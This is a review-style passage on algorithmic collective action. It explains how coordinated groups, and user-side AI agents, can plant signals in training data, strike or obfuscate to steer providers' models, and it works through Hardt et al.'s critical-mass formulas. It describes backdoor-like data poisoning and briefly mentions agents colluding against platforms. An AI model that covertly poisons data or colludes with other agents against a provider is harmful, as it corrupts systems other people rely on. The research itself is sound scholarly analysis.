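# Can coordinated user-side agents steer institutions' AI systems toward users' interests?

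## What it means for a group to steer an institution's AI system

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank, screen, pay and advise people. An institutional AI system is one that an organisation (the provider) runs and that makes or shapes decisions about many people. Most of these systems learn from data, much of which comes from the people they affect, so those people have some influence over what the system learns if they act together. Algorithmic collective action is a group's coordinated change to its data or behaviour, intended to change what a provider's algorithm does. Users were trying this long before machine learning researchers formalised it mathematically in 2023. AI agents that act for users have since become capable enough to raise the question of whether they could do the coordinating.

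Suppose a freelance marketplace wants to label each résumé with the skills it shows, so that clients can search by skill. The company trains a model to do this instead of having staff read the résumés. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied this task with nearly 30,000 real résumés from a gig platform and ten possible skills, including web developer and database administrator. A model that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier. Its training data here are résumés paired with the correct labels, and training adjusts the model until its labels match the correct ones as often as possible. The company then runs the trained model on résumés that were not in the training data.

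Suppose a group of freelancers wants the "software developer" tag to be easier to get. Members who already have the tag agree to insert a dash that nobody else uses, and that a client would hardly notice, after every twentieth word of their résumés. The next time the provider trains its model, the dash often appears alongside "software developer", and the model may learn to treat it as evidence of the skill. If it does, any freelancer who adds the dash has a better chance of getting the tag. The dash is a signal, which is a feature that members add to their data so that the model links it to an outcome.

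One freelancer could not do this alone. A model fits patterns that hold across many examples, and a single résumé with a strange dash in it is too little to form one. On a platform with millions of users, one person contributes only a tiny share of the data.

A group has more power than its size suggests, and the reason is easiest to see in the notation of Hardt and colleagues. Let α be the fraction of people who belong to the group, or collective. Let P₀ be the data as they would be without any campaign, and Q the data of members after they have made the agreed change. The provider trains on the mixture

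P = αQ + (1 − α)P₀.

With α at 0.01, 99% of the provider's data is unchanged, and the model treats ordinary résumés much as before. But nearly every résumé with the dash comes from the group. A small group can therefore have influence if its members supply most of the examples with a feature that others don't use. They must all choose the same feature, because if a thousand people each add a different mark, each mark appears in only one person's data and doesn't form a pattern.

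Critical mass is the smallest α at which some strategy reaches a chosen level of success. It can be tiny, since fewer than 125 altered résumés out of 25,000 were enough in one version of the experiment. But a group may need to be larger if it wants the classifier to ignore a feature, such as the length of a video. The better that feature predicts the correct label, the larger the group has to be, because the model still learns to use it from everyone else's data. The group also needs to know what the whole population's data look like. An individual rarely knows this, but members can estimate it by pooling their records.

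Much the same applies to a recommender, a system that picks songs, videos or posts for each user. Its training data mostly record what people do, such as which songs they play or put together in a playlist. A group changes these data by changing what its members do, with the aim of making some item more prominent.

### Before and after training

The freelancers in the example first put the dash into résumés that the model will learn from, which is training-time action, and later into résumés that they want the finished model to tag, which is deployment-time action. Many real campaigns involve only one of these. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) collects 30 documented cases from forums, newspapers and research papers. Among them are fan fiction writers who published irreverent stories to confuse the services that gather text for AI training. Uber drivers, by contrast, have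 logged out of the app together so that it registers a shortage and raises prices, then logged back in to collect the higher fares. They misled a working system about supply without teaching a model anything. Many of the 30 cases do not change any system. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for instance, pool their ratings of the people who post tasks so that others know whom to avoid.

What a group can achieve depends partly on when it acts. Deployment-time action works immediately but stops working when members stop. Training-time action has no effect until the provider next trains its model, but that effect can outlast the campaign. It also requires a system that learns. Some providers allocate work by a fixed procedure, which a group can exploit but not change. Sigg and colleagues conclude that a fixed procedure gives a collective fewer ways to exert influence and generally smaller gains.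 *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, a summary of this line of research from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that ride-hailing workers have little or no leverage where there are more workers than work.

### Data poisoning and strategic classification

The freelancers' plan to use the dash resembles data poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It particularly resembles a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

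Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the technical similarity to data poisoning but describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". Members change their own data, openly or not, because the firm's goals differ from theirs. Poisoning researchers have mostly studied how an attacker can make a model perform worse, whereas freelancers have good reason to want the tagging to work well in general, since a marketplace with useless tags will lose clients.

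This distinction is fair, but it depends entirely on who is acting and why, and a training file shows neither. NIST counts it as a violation of a model's integrity when someone makes the model produce the predictions they want instead of the intended ones, which the dash does. One person with a thousand fake accounts could leave the same traces as a thousand freelancers, so a provider can reasonably treat the campaign as an attack. Activists sometimes use the word "poisoning" themselves. The Common Ground Workshop's *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems* (2026) lists data poisoning among the ways communities can keep companies from using their data.

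Strategic classification is another related field, and it also differs in technique. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books that nobody read. In the paper's model, the institution first publishes its rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x may then change them to y, at a cost c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person makes the change exactly when some acceptable y has a cost below 2. The institution must choose a rule that stays accurate when people respond in this way.

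Freelancers who stuff their résumés with the keywords that screening software looks for are doing what the parents do. Each acts alone and takes an existing rule as given. In algorithmic collective action, the members move first. They anticipate how the provider will train its model and change the data accordingly, which is why Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues call their work a "conceptual reversal" of the older theory. The distinction is less clear once a provider retrains on data that people have gamed. If enough parents buy books, the next model will learn that buying books predicts little, although no parent intended this.

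### Success for whom?

When researchers report that a collective succeeded, they usually mean that it changed the system. In the résumé study, success is the share of test résumés that receive the desired tag after someone adds the dash. This is a reasonable measure of whether the system changed, but it doesn't show whether the change serves the collective's members or whether it serves users as a whole. These three questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

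Steering a system may not benefit the group's members. A freelancer who gains a tag may receive only enquiries for jobs they cannot do, or may lose their account when the platform notices. Average gains can also be misleading. In Sigg and colleagues' model of delivery drivers, refusing low offers always raises average earnings, but an individual driver no longer benefits from taking part once there are too many drivers.

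The campaign may not help users as a whole, because places near the top of a search page are scarce. If the dash lifts some freelancers, it pushes down others who have the skill but never heard of the campaign, and clients get worse matches. A group can instead use the same method to benefit outsiders. Hardt and colleagues mention members who alter their data to help a vulnerable minority get better decisions. But users seldom have a single interest. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that real campaigns tend to be split among several groups with their own sizes and strategies, even when they share a broad objective. Groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a collective that achieved nearly 100% of its objective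 alone could drop to about 25% when a second one targeted the same model.

### Why groups fail to form

Even a campaign that would benefit every member may never start, a problem the economist Mancur Olson made famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it arises when what I receive depends mainly on what others contribute, when contributing takes more from me than it gives back, and when my decision has little effect on theirs. I then do better by leaving the work to others, whatever they do, and if everyone reasons like this, nobody does the work. Free riding means gaining from the group's action without sharing the burden. David Hume had already seen that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow while a thousand cannot, and Olson developed the point that the problem gets worse as groups grow. He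 proposed attaching private benefits to membership, as when a union offers its members cheaper insurance. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that overcame the problem and managed shared resources themselves, without state control or private ownership.

Hardt and colleagues adapt Olson's reasoning to their setting. Say that joining costs c, that a member of a collective of size α gets a benefit S(α), and that an outsider gets a fraction γ of that benefit for free. Joining is worthwhile if S(α) − c > γS(α), or equivalently

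S(α) > c / (1 − γ).

Past that point the group sustains itself, since everyone has a reason to join. Before it, someone has to subsidise the early members. In an invented example, the group's success, S, runs from 0 to 1, and each member gives up 0.1 by joining. If outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once S exceeds 0.2. If they get nine tenths, S would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The freelancers are close to this second case, because anyone who hears about the dash can use it without helping to teach it to the model.

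### Agents that act for users

A user-side agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that acts for a user in dealings with a provider. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) describe language model agents as systems that can plan and carry out complex digital tasks with limited human input. They distinguish "agent advocates", which represent the user alone, from "platform agents", which may look the same to the user but follow the business logic of the company that controls them. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) date the technical turning point to late 2025. Before then, agents could search and summarise but failed at too many of the other tasks people wanted done online. They also distinguish these agents from older bots such as price scrapers, because an agent can act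 with its user's authority and stay within what that user is entitled to do.

An agent that helps one user without changing the provider's model isn't steering that model. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), for example, users who exported their data from several platforms and gave it to an ordinary language model got better personalisation than any single platform's data allowed, but this did not change the platforms' own models.

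Many agents can also act alike by accident, which affects the system but doesn't necessarily benefit anyone. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 copies of one GPT model chose between two roads in daily rounds. A road used by n of the 50 takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split means an hour for everyone. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, the agents spread out fairly well and averaged 64 minutes. When one added sentence warned that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. At a split of 47 to 3, any agent on the busy road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did, and none of the ten populations tested broke out of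 this pattern within 100 rounds.

Two other model families showed the same tendency without getting stuck, so only one model produced the extreme result. Groups of people given the same warning stayed near an even split. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so users who had delegated the choice would have had longer trips because their agents were similar.

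The remaining possibility is that many agents carry out an agreed plan, and only this is algorithmic collective action in the full sense. Pattison and colleagues expect that agents could identify grievances that users share and coordinate complaints or departures, though they also warn of collusion. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which plans would suit agents. It reports an experiment in which 16 language models and a set of human subjects had to name, say, a city or a letter of the alphabet without communicating. Some had to match a partner, some had to differ from one, and some could give any valid answer. Even with no reason to match, copies of the same model agreed more often than people did. The copies gave the same answer 72% of the time when they had to match, against 31% for people, and 27% of the time when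 they had to differ, against 4% for people.

The result fits the two cases above rather well, though naming cities is very different from changing a provider's model, and agents with a shared plan could tell each other what to do. Planting a signal requires every agent to do the same thing, which these models do easily. A plan for sharing out roads or working hours would have to assign roles explicitly, because the agents need to do different things.

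Agreement among agents would not solve Olson's problem either. Agents could make c much smaller, since finding other members, choosing a mark and inserting it all take software little effort, but they would not by themselves change γ. As long as joining has any downside, such as the risk of a ban, an agent acting for a single freelancer has the same reason as that freelancer to learn about the dash and let others do the teaching.

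## User campaigns and user-side software before the theory, 2006 to 2022

Most of the 30 cases that Sigg and colleagues collected involve people who earn money through a platform, such as drivers, freelancers and musicians. The researchers distinguish three approaches: sharing information, changing the data that a system learns from, and acting together on a system already in use. Eight cases involve only sharing information. Few cases clearly involve changing training data, and one of those was still only theoretical. In that scheme, called FoggySight, people would post ambiguous photos to shield one another from face recognition. Because the entries rarely include outcomes, the archive is better evidence of what people tried than of what works.

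### Drivers, clickworkers and fans

Sharing information is the easiest of the three. Mechanical Turk workers pool their ratings of pay and fairness on the website Turkopticon. Uber drivers tell each other in group chats whether areas the app marks as high-priced really pay more. This is useful even if few people take part, but it doesn't change the platform's system. Going from shared information to joint action is harder. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of more than 100 Mechanical Turk workers in which stalling and friction were the main obstacles.

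The Uber drivers who logged out together were trying to raise the price of rides. Any gain came from passengers and was bound to be brief, because the shortage they created would end once they logged back in. Drivers for Amazon Flex, the company's delivery service, hung phones in trees and synced them with the phones they carried, which gave them an advantage where offers depended on location. This did not create more deliveries, so any work they gained was taken from other drivers.

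The archive also includes bots that feed false reports to the navigation app Waze. Security researchers demonstrated a version in which simulated devices imitate a traffic jam so that the app sends cars elsewhere. One person can run all the devices, so the bots hardly require a group. This is a fake-account attack, in which one actor poses as many independent users. Residents of a quiet street could use it as easily as someone who wants an empty road.

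There is better evidence that music fans' campaigns worked, because providers changed their systems to stop them. Xiao and colleagues spent two years observing 43 organisers of Chinese fan clubs, who work out how a ranking seems to behave and then instruct huge numbers of ordinary fans. In December 2020 the social media platform Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly pushed their idols up the main one. In 2023 the South Korean streaming service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to lift songs in its charts. Both campaigns clearly influenced the rankings, but they made the lists less useful to anyone who wanted to see news or popular music.

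Other groups pressured the company without trying to manipulate its algorithm. Xiao and colleagues describe a protest by 2,278 community leaders on Reddit that cut millions of readers off from large parts of the site. The company agreed to negotiate. Success on this scale is unusual. More than 99% of Change.org petitions for better privacy never reach "victory" status.

### TrackMeNot and AdNauseam

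All these campaigns depended on people remembering to do something. Software could do it for them, as two browser extensions showed. Both were early user-side agents, though neither used a language model. The first was TrackMeNot, which Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released in 2006. It continually sends decoy queries to a search engine so that the user's real searches are hard to pick out. A press release from AdNauseam, their later project with designer Mushon Zer-Aviv, calls this tactic obfuscation, which means giving data gatherers misleading, ambiguous or false data.

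AdNauseam, released in 2014, applies the same idea to advertising. Advertising networks record which ads a person clicks to infer their interests. The extension interferes with this by simulating clicks, as Howe and Nissenbaum explain in *Engineering Privacy and Protest*. It finds the ads on a page using the lists of an existing ad blocker, uBlock Origin, and can hide them from the user. It then sends the request that a browser would send if someone had clicked, but doesn't run any code that comes back, since ads sometimes carry malware. The user sets the probability that the extension will click any given ad, from 0 to 100%.

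An ordinary ad blocker would protect the user without any clicking. The false clicks were a form of protest, but Howe and Nissenbaum also wanted to protect other people, because they regard privacy as a collective good, like clean air. If enough users send false clicks, the network's pooled data become less accurate and therefore less valuable, which also helps people who have never heard of the extension. Advertisers usually pay for each click, so they may also come to distrust networks that charge them for false ones.

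This is the hard case of Olson's problem, because people get nearly all of the collective benefit without joining, so that benefit gives them no reason to join. AdNauseam also gave its users private reasons to join, since it blocked ads and offered some protection from malware.

The plan to protect others also had a technical weakness. A user who clicks every ad is easy to spot, and the network can discard all their clicks. The user is then no longer profiled, but the data on everyone else stay clean. A user who clicks only a few ads is harder to detect and may do more to pollute the pooled data, if the network cannot tell false clicks from real ones. Howe and Nissenbaum knew that a network could tell them apart by responding to a click with code that has to run before the click counts, because AdNauseam never runs that code.

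Howe and Nissenbaum tested AdNauseam on between 15 and 85 popular websites, depending on the test. It contacted fewer outside companies and loaded pages faster than the widely used Adblock Plus, though it did less well than uBlock Origin. These tests showed that it was a decent ad blocker, but not whether networks registered its decoy clicks or whether the clicks changed anyone's profile. Howe and Nissenbaum left both questions to future work. Because of their principles, the extension never sent data back to them, which made the questions harder to answer. The technology site Input later reported tests in which Google failed to filter out most of AdNauseam's clicks. That partly answers the first question but not the second, because a network can count a click without changing the user's profile.

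Critics accused AdNauseam of click fraud. Howe and Nissenbaum replied that fraudsters click to make money, which its users do not, and that a script a person has chosen to run is that person's proxy. The second point would apply equally to any user-side agent today. It makes the user responsible for the clicks, but advertisers still pay for clicks that nobody meant.

Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome Web Store at the start of 2017. Its makers had distributed more than 50,000 copies over about six months, mostly through that store. Motherboard (2017) published Google's email, which cited a rule that an extension must have a single purpose that is clear to users. The makers replied that AdNauseam's single purpose was to resist surveillance by advertising networks. According to their post on a Princeton University blog, *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”*, Google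 then told them that one extension should not both block and hide ads. Nearly all ad blockers do both, and Google continued to offer several, including uBlock Origin.

Google's actual reason is therefore uncertain. AdNauseam's makers guessed that the company objected to their support for Do Not Track, a standard under which websites promise not to track visitors who ask them not to. A more obvious difference is that AdNauseam clicks on ads, unlike the blockers that stayed in the store, and Google sells advertising by the click. Google did not reply when Motherboard asked.

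The removal mattered because Chrome had 54% of the desktop browser market. AdNauseam (2017) stated that Google had also blocked manual installation, though Motherboard reported that users could still install the extension in Chrome's developer mode. *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025) reports that AdNauseam still works on Firefox, Opera, Edge and Brave, but Chrome users have to install it manually. Other user-side agents could also be blocked if they are distributed through a company whose systems they are meant to influence.

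### Protective optimization technologies

Computer scientists who worried about unfair algorithms in these years mostly designed remedies for providers to apply. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) objects that a provider may have neither the incentive nor the means to apply them. The same group proposed tools for the people affected, called protective optimization technologies. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) defines these as interventions from outside a system that correct, shift or expose its harms without the provider's cooperation, and counts AdNauseam and the Uber log-outs as examples.

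They also set out the problem mathematically. A provider receives inputs x from the world and chooses its settings θ to maximise its own utility U. People outside can change the inputs to x′, at a cost C(x → x′). They want the settings that result to score well on a measure B of social benefit. So they look for an x′ that makes C low and B(θ*) high, where

θ* = arg max U(x′, θ).

θ* is whatever the provider will choose once it sees the changed inputs. The people affected move first and plan around the provider's response, as the freelancers with the dash do.

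Kulynych and colleagues tried this on a simulated bank. The bank trained a model on 800 past loans to predict which applicants would repay, and the model wrongly refused some people with little money in their accounts. The researchers searched for additional loans that other people could take out and repay so that the retrained model would treat this group better. Ten such loans, or 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the group by nine. The reduction was seven when people outside the campaign also took out loans.

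Ten loans had a striking effect, but the result depended on generous assumptions. The researchers had the bank's data and could retrain its model to see what each loan would do. The campaign also needed people with the right characteristics who could afford to borrow and repay. As the loans added up, the model began to approve more people who would not repay, especially from the seventh loan onwards. Kulynych and colleagues also doubted whether easier credit would help the poor in the long run, since it can leave them with expensive debts.

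Their other case was Leonia, a New Jersey town next to a busy route into New York, where Waze sent drivers through residential streets. They calculated which streets to slow down, for example with speed bumps or lower limits, so that the detour would no longer save time. They estimated that Waze starts routing drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make each chosen street take 75% longer to drive, that threshold would fall to 19. But residents would lose time too, and the traffic would probably go through another town. The plan also required a local government rather than a crowd of users to carry it out. The researchers also worried that if several groups deployed such tools against each other, those with the most knowledge and resources would win.

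### Data strikes and data leverage

Another group of researchers reasoned that because companies need users' data, users should be able to bargain by withholding it. Users had gone on strike before, and casilli.fr's *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) describes a 2009 strike against the terms of service of the Spanish social network Tuenti. But according to *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019), organisers had no guidance on how many users they would need. To provide some, the three researchers simulated strikes against a film recommender.

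The researchers used a public collection of one million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. Participants in a data strike delete their ratings but keep using the service as guests, while those in a boycott also leave the service. The researchers trained a standard recommender without the participants' data, for 16 group sizes between 0.01% and 99% of users, and repeated each simulation 250 times with different participants. They measured the damage by counting hits, which are films that a user had rated at least four stars out of five. For a user with ten hits among the ratings set aside for testing, the score was the share of those ten that appeared in the recommender's top ten for that user. Users who had left the service scored zero.

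With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of hits. A boycott by 30% of users reduced this to 53.9%, while a strike of the same size reduced it to 76.7%. On this measure, personalisation adds only 1.4 points over showing everyone the same ranking of films by average rating, so the 30% strike removed about half of that gain. A strike by 37.5% of users lowered the recommender's performance to that of a method from 1999.

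A strike did less harm to a larger recommender. With 20 million ratings, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation, and most of that loss fell on the strikers, who could no longer get recommendations based on their own tastes. Users who didn't strike lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller collection. Doing comparable harm to them took a strike by 77% of users. At a large company, strikers therefore bear most of the loss while other users hardly notice, which is the reverse of free riding on a successful campaign.

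Strikes by people with similar tastes had more concentrated effects. When half of the women in the smaller collection withheld their data, accuracy fell about four times as much for the other women as for the men, although the women's loss was still under half a per cent. For horror fans, the ratio was about seven. A rival service might win over such a group, but the strike does the most harm to the people most like the strikers.

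Vincent and colleagues considered 30% participation realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some time boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. This is weak evidence, since people who once avoided some brand will not all join the same strike. Quartz calculated that 30% of Netflix's customers would be about 55 million people.

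*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) placed strikes in a wider framework. It defines data leverage as the power people have because technologies depend on data from the public, and it names three ways to use that power. People can withhold data, as in a strike, alter it (data poisoning), or redirect it to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

A model improves quickly with its first data and slowly after that, so redirecting data to a small competitor helps it more than withholding the same data hurts a large company. Vincent and Hecht simulated this effect in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* Vincent and colleagues draw on that work to estimate that data from 20% of a system's users could bring a rival to around 80% of the best performance it could reach. Contributors can also keep using the original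 service. However, a better model does not guarantee that the rival will attract customers or capital, and without those the large company has little reason to change.

Altering data offered small groups the most power over the provider's own system. Vincent and colleagues cite security research in which an attacker noticeably altered a classifier's behaviour by changing less than 1% of its training data. They also imagine a group that poisons its data, then offers the company a way to undo the damage in return for concessions. But poisoning takes more skill and may break computer fraud laws. If the company detects and deletes the false data, the group has only withheld its data, as in a strike.

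Keeping a group together was a problem for all three. The researcher Ali Alkhatib said in MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) that it is hard to get people to follow through, and that people who use a search engine for five seconds may not see themselves as part of a lasting community. Vincent and colleagues hoped that software like AdNauseam could automate strikes and poisoning, and show participants how much data a company had lost so that they could see their effort having some effect.

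They also asked for a catalogue that would let organisers predict how a given number of participants would affect a given technology. No general method for making such predictions existed yet, and the existing results were too scattered to provide one. Kulynych and colleagues had written that AdNauseam needed a "critical mass of users" to have an observable effect, but did not say how many users that was. Thirty per cent of users had halved the value of personalisation in one film recommender and reduced it by less in a larger one, while ten well-chosen loans had shifted a simulated bank.

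## 2023: how few people can change what a classifier learns

In 2023 Hardt and colleagues gave organisers the general method they had lacked, a formula relating a collective's success to its size and a few properties of the data. The formula implies that a very small group can succeed if it picks a rare enough signal. They also ran an experiment with freelancers' résumés.

### The model

Each person in the model is a pair (x, y). The features x might be the text of a résumé, and the label y might be "software developer". As in the freelancers' example, the provider trains its classifier, f, on the mixture

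P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the original data and P* (Q in that example) is the members' altered data.

A group that wants to plant a signal chooses a target label y* and a function g that adds the signal, so that g(x) is the résumé x with dashes in it. Its success is

S(α) = Pr{f(g(x)) = y*}

for a random x from the original population. A success of 0.9 therefore means that nine people in ten would get the tag if they added the dashes, whether or not they belong to the group.

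Hardt and colleagues show that success depends on three other quantities. The first, ξ, measures how unusual the signal is by the share of the original population whose data already look as if they carry it. If one résumé in a thousand already has such dashes, ξ is 0.001.

The suboptimality gap, Δ, measures how much less likely the target label is than the most common label among people who have the signal by chance. Each kind of résumé with dashes has its own difference between these two probabilities, and Δ is the largest. It is 0 if the target is the most common label for every kind, and 1 if some kind always has one particular label other than the target.

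Finally, ε measures how far the provider's classifier falls short of the best possible one, which gives each x its most common label in the training data.

### Outvoting everyone else

The group has the most power if members can change both their features and their labels. Each member then submits (g(x), y*), adding the dashes and claiming the target tag. An ideal classifier predicts the most common label for a given set of features, so the members need to outnumber everyone else who has the signal.

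Suppose a platform has a million résumés and 1% of freelancers join, or 10,000 members. If ξ is 0.001, 990 of the other 990,000 résumés have the dashes by chance. Suppose also that Δ = 1, the worst case, and that none of the 990 has the target tag.

If résumés with dashes were otherwise identical, everyone who used the dashes would get the tag, because the members' 10,000 résumés outnumber the outsiders' 990. But résumés differ, and an ideal classifier treats each kind separately. The 990 might all be of kinds that few members have. Outsiders can prevent the tag on a kind of résumé only if they have at least as many résumés with dashes of that kind as the members do, so the kinds where they succeed include at most 990 of the members' 10,000 résumés, or 9.9%. Members are a random sample of the population in this model, so those kinds also make up at most 9.9% of everyone's résumés. The group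 is guaranteed success on the rest, which is at least 90.1%.

The same reasoning gives the general formula for an ideal classifier:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Here (1 − α)ξ is the share of the data that comes from outsiders with the signal, and α is the members' share. Δ reduces the outsiders' weight if some of them have the target label anyway. Solving for α gives an upper limit on the critical mass for a chosen level of success, S*:

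α* ≤ Δξ / (1 − S* + Δξ).

With Δ = 1, the two formulas give these results:

| Share of people who already have the signal (ξ) | Success guaranteed to a 1% group | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.1% | 0.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.10% |

If the signal is ten times rarer, the group needs only about a tenth as many people. A group that picks a fairly common signal has almost no guarantee of success, though it may still do better than the worst case. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) derives a tighter guarantee by checking each kind of input separately. As the group grows, the guarantee covers one kind of input after another, so the guaranteed success rises in steps.

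Real classifiers are not ideal, and for them the formula becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] · ξ.

If Δ is 1 and one résumé in a thousand has the signal, a 1% group is guaranteed 87.6% success at ε = 0.1 and about 50% at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 there is no guarantee. A better classifier is therefore easier to steer, because it also learns the group's planted pattern better.

The version that Hardt and colleagues published in 2023 was different. It subtracted a separate term for the classifier's imperfection:

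S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε).

Etienne Gauthier found a mistake in the proof, and Hardt and colleagues corrected it in an August 2024 revision by changing the definition of ε. In both versions, the classifier chooses the most likely label under a distribution that differs slightly from that of the data. Originally, ε limited the total difference between the two distributions, but it now limits the difference in label probabilities for each input with the signal.

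The difference matters for small groups. Under the original definition, a classifier with ε = 0.02 could in effect misread the labels of 2% of its training data. If those included the entire contribution of a 1% group, the group would achieve nothing, although the old formula guaranteed it 88%. The corrected theorem rules this out by assuming that the provider's model learns a rare pattern about as well as a common one, which would have to be tested on real models. Gauthier and colleagues kept the original definition and proved a different guarantee, which for a rare signal applies only if the group's share of the data exceeds ε/(1 − ε).

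### When members cannot change their labels

People can usually add a harmless signal to their own data, but they may not be able to change its label, because a client assigned it or it records a real event. Hardt and colleagues therefore analysed a second strategy, in which members add the signal only if their data already has the target label. The freelancers with the "software developer" tag used this strategy.

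The strategy needs the extra assumption that, for every kind of person x, the target label has at least some probability p > 0. This is necessary because an ideal classifier classifies each kind of résumé separately. If no database specialist ever has the "software developer" tag, no member can supply a database specialist's résumé with both the dashes and the tag, so the classifier has no example from which to learn that the combination is possible.

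For an ideal classifier, the guarantee is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · (ξ/α).

Suppose again that ξ is 0.001 and that 1% of people take part, counting those who have nothing to change. If p is 0.5, the group is still guaranteed 90% success. If p is 0.1, the guarantee drops to 10%, and restoring it to 90% would take 9% of the population. With an imperfect classifier, there is no guarantee unless p exceeds ε/(1 − ε), however rare the signal is.

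Few real populations satisfy this assumption for every possible x. Hardt and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to, for example, the 99% of people for whom p is reasonably large, and accepting some loss for the rest. Gauthier and colleagues improved the strategy by having members who lack the target label keep the signal out of their data. A freelancer without the tag who uses the dashes would remove them, so that the model doesn't learn the wrong association from any member's résumé.

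### Erasing a signal

A group may instead want the classifier to ignore a feature, such as a video's length or a sensitive personal characteristic. Here g(x) is a person's data with that feature removed, and the group succeeds to the extent that f(x) = f(g(x)), meaning that the feature doesn't affect the label.

Members leave their features alone and change their labels. Each adopts the label that is most common among people who are alike in every other respect. The difficulty depends on τ, which measures how much the feature changes the probabilities of the labels, on average, once everything else is known. For an ideal classifier,

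S(α) ≥ 1 − 2((1 − α)/α) · τ.

If knowing a video's length shifts these probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point on average, a 2% group is enough to guarantee 90% success. A shift of one point raises the requirement to 17%, and five points raises it to half the population. A small group can therefore count on erasing a feature only if the feature had little effect on decisions to begin with.

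Members also need to know which label to adopt, and estimating this from their pooled records takes a lot of data. Gauthier and colleagues simulated a platform that rates cars and calculated that a group of 100,000 could identify the right labels if each led the next-best label by about 3% of the whole population. They expect their guarantee for erasing to be of little practical use in most cases, because the estimates would be too uncertain.

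### Steering a model's parameters

The classifier in these theorems can learn any pattern in the data, but many real models are more constrained. They have a fixed number of numerical parameters, θ, and training adjusts their values to minimise a loss, which measures the model's errors on the training data. Hardt and colleagues asked whether a group could push the provider towards particular parameter values, θ*.

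They began with convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so that training can reliably find the bottom. At the bottom the gradient, or slope, is zero. The group therefore needs to make the average gradient zero at θ*. The original data pull away from θ*, and members submit data that pull in exactly the opposite direction. If g₀ is the strength of the original data's pull at θ* and g′ is the strength of the members' pull, the critical mass is at most

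α* ≤ g₀ / (g′ + g₀).

In an invented example, a delivery company estimates how long a job takes by averaging the times that drivers report. The average is 30 minutes, and some drivers want to raise it to 33. If 10% of drivers take part, each must report 60 minutes. If only 1% take part, they can still raise the average to 33, but each must report 330 minutes, which no one would believe.

The theorem assumes that members can submit data as extreme as the plan requires, that they know how strongly everyone else's data pull on the model, and that the provider minimises the loss exactly. A group does less well if the provider limits how extreme a data point can be. The group does better if the model it wants already fits the original data fairly well, since g₀ is then small. Hardt and colleagues also considered a group that wants a certain gain for its members but has no particular model in mind.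 Such a group can be smaller if slight changes to the model benefit its members a lot.

Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses. Providers train them by gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that reduces the loss. For this case, Hardt and colleagues assume a much more powerful group, which sees the current model at every step and can change its data before the next one. The group chooses data that cancels the effect of everyone else's and adds a small push towards θ*. Each step then shrinks the remaining distance to θ* by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction were 1%, less than 1% of the original distance would be left after 500 steps.

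This works only if the group can supply suitable data at every point on the straight line from the starting model to θ*. That is hard for a small group wherever the original data pull strongly in another direction. The group also needs to see the model between training steps, which users rarely can. Hardt and colleagues compare their set-up to federated learning, in which users' devices take part in training a shared model. Freelancers on an ordinary platform have no such access, so they can learn little from this theorem about what they could achieve.

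### The résumé experiment

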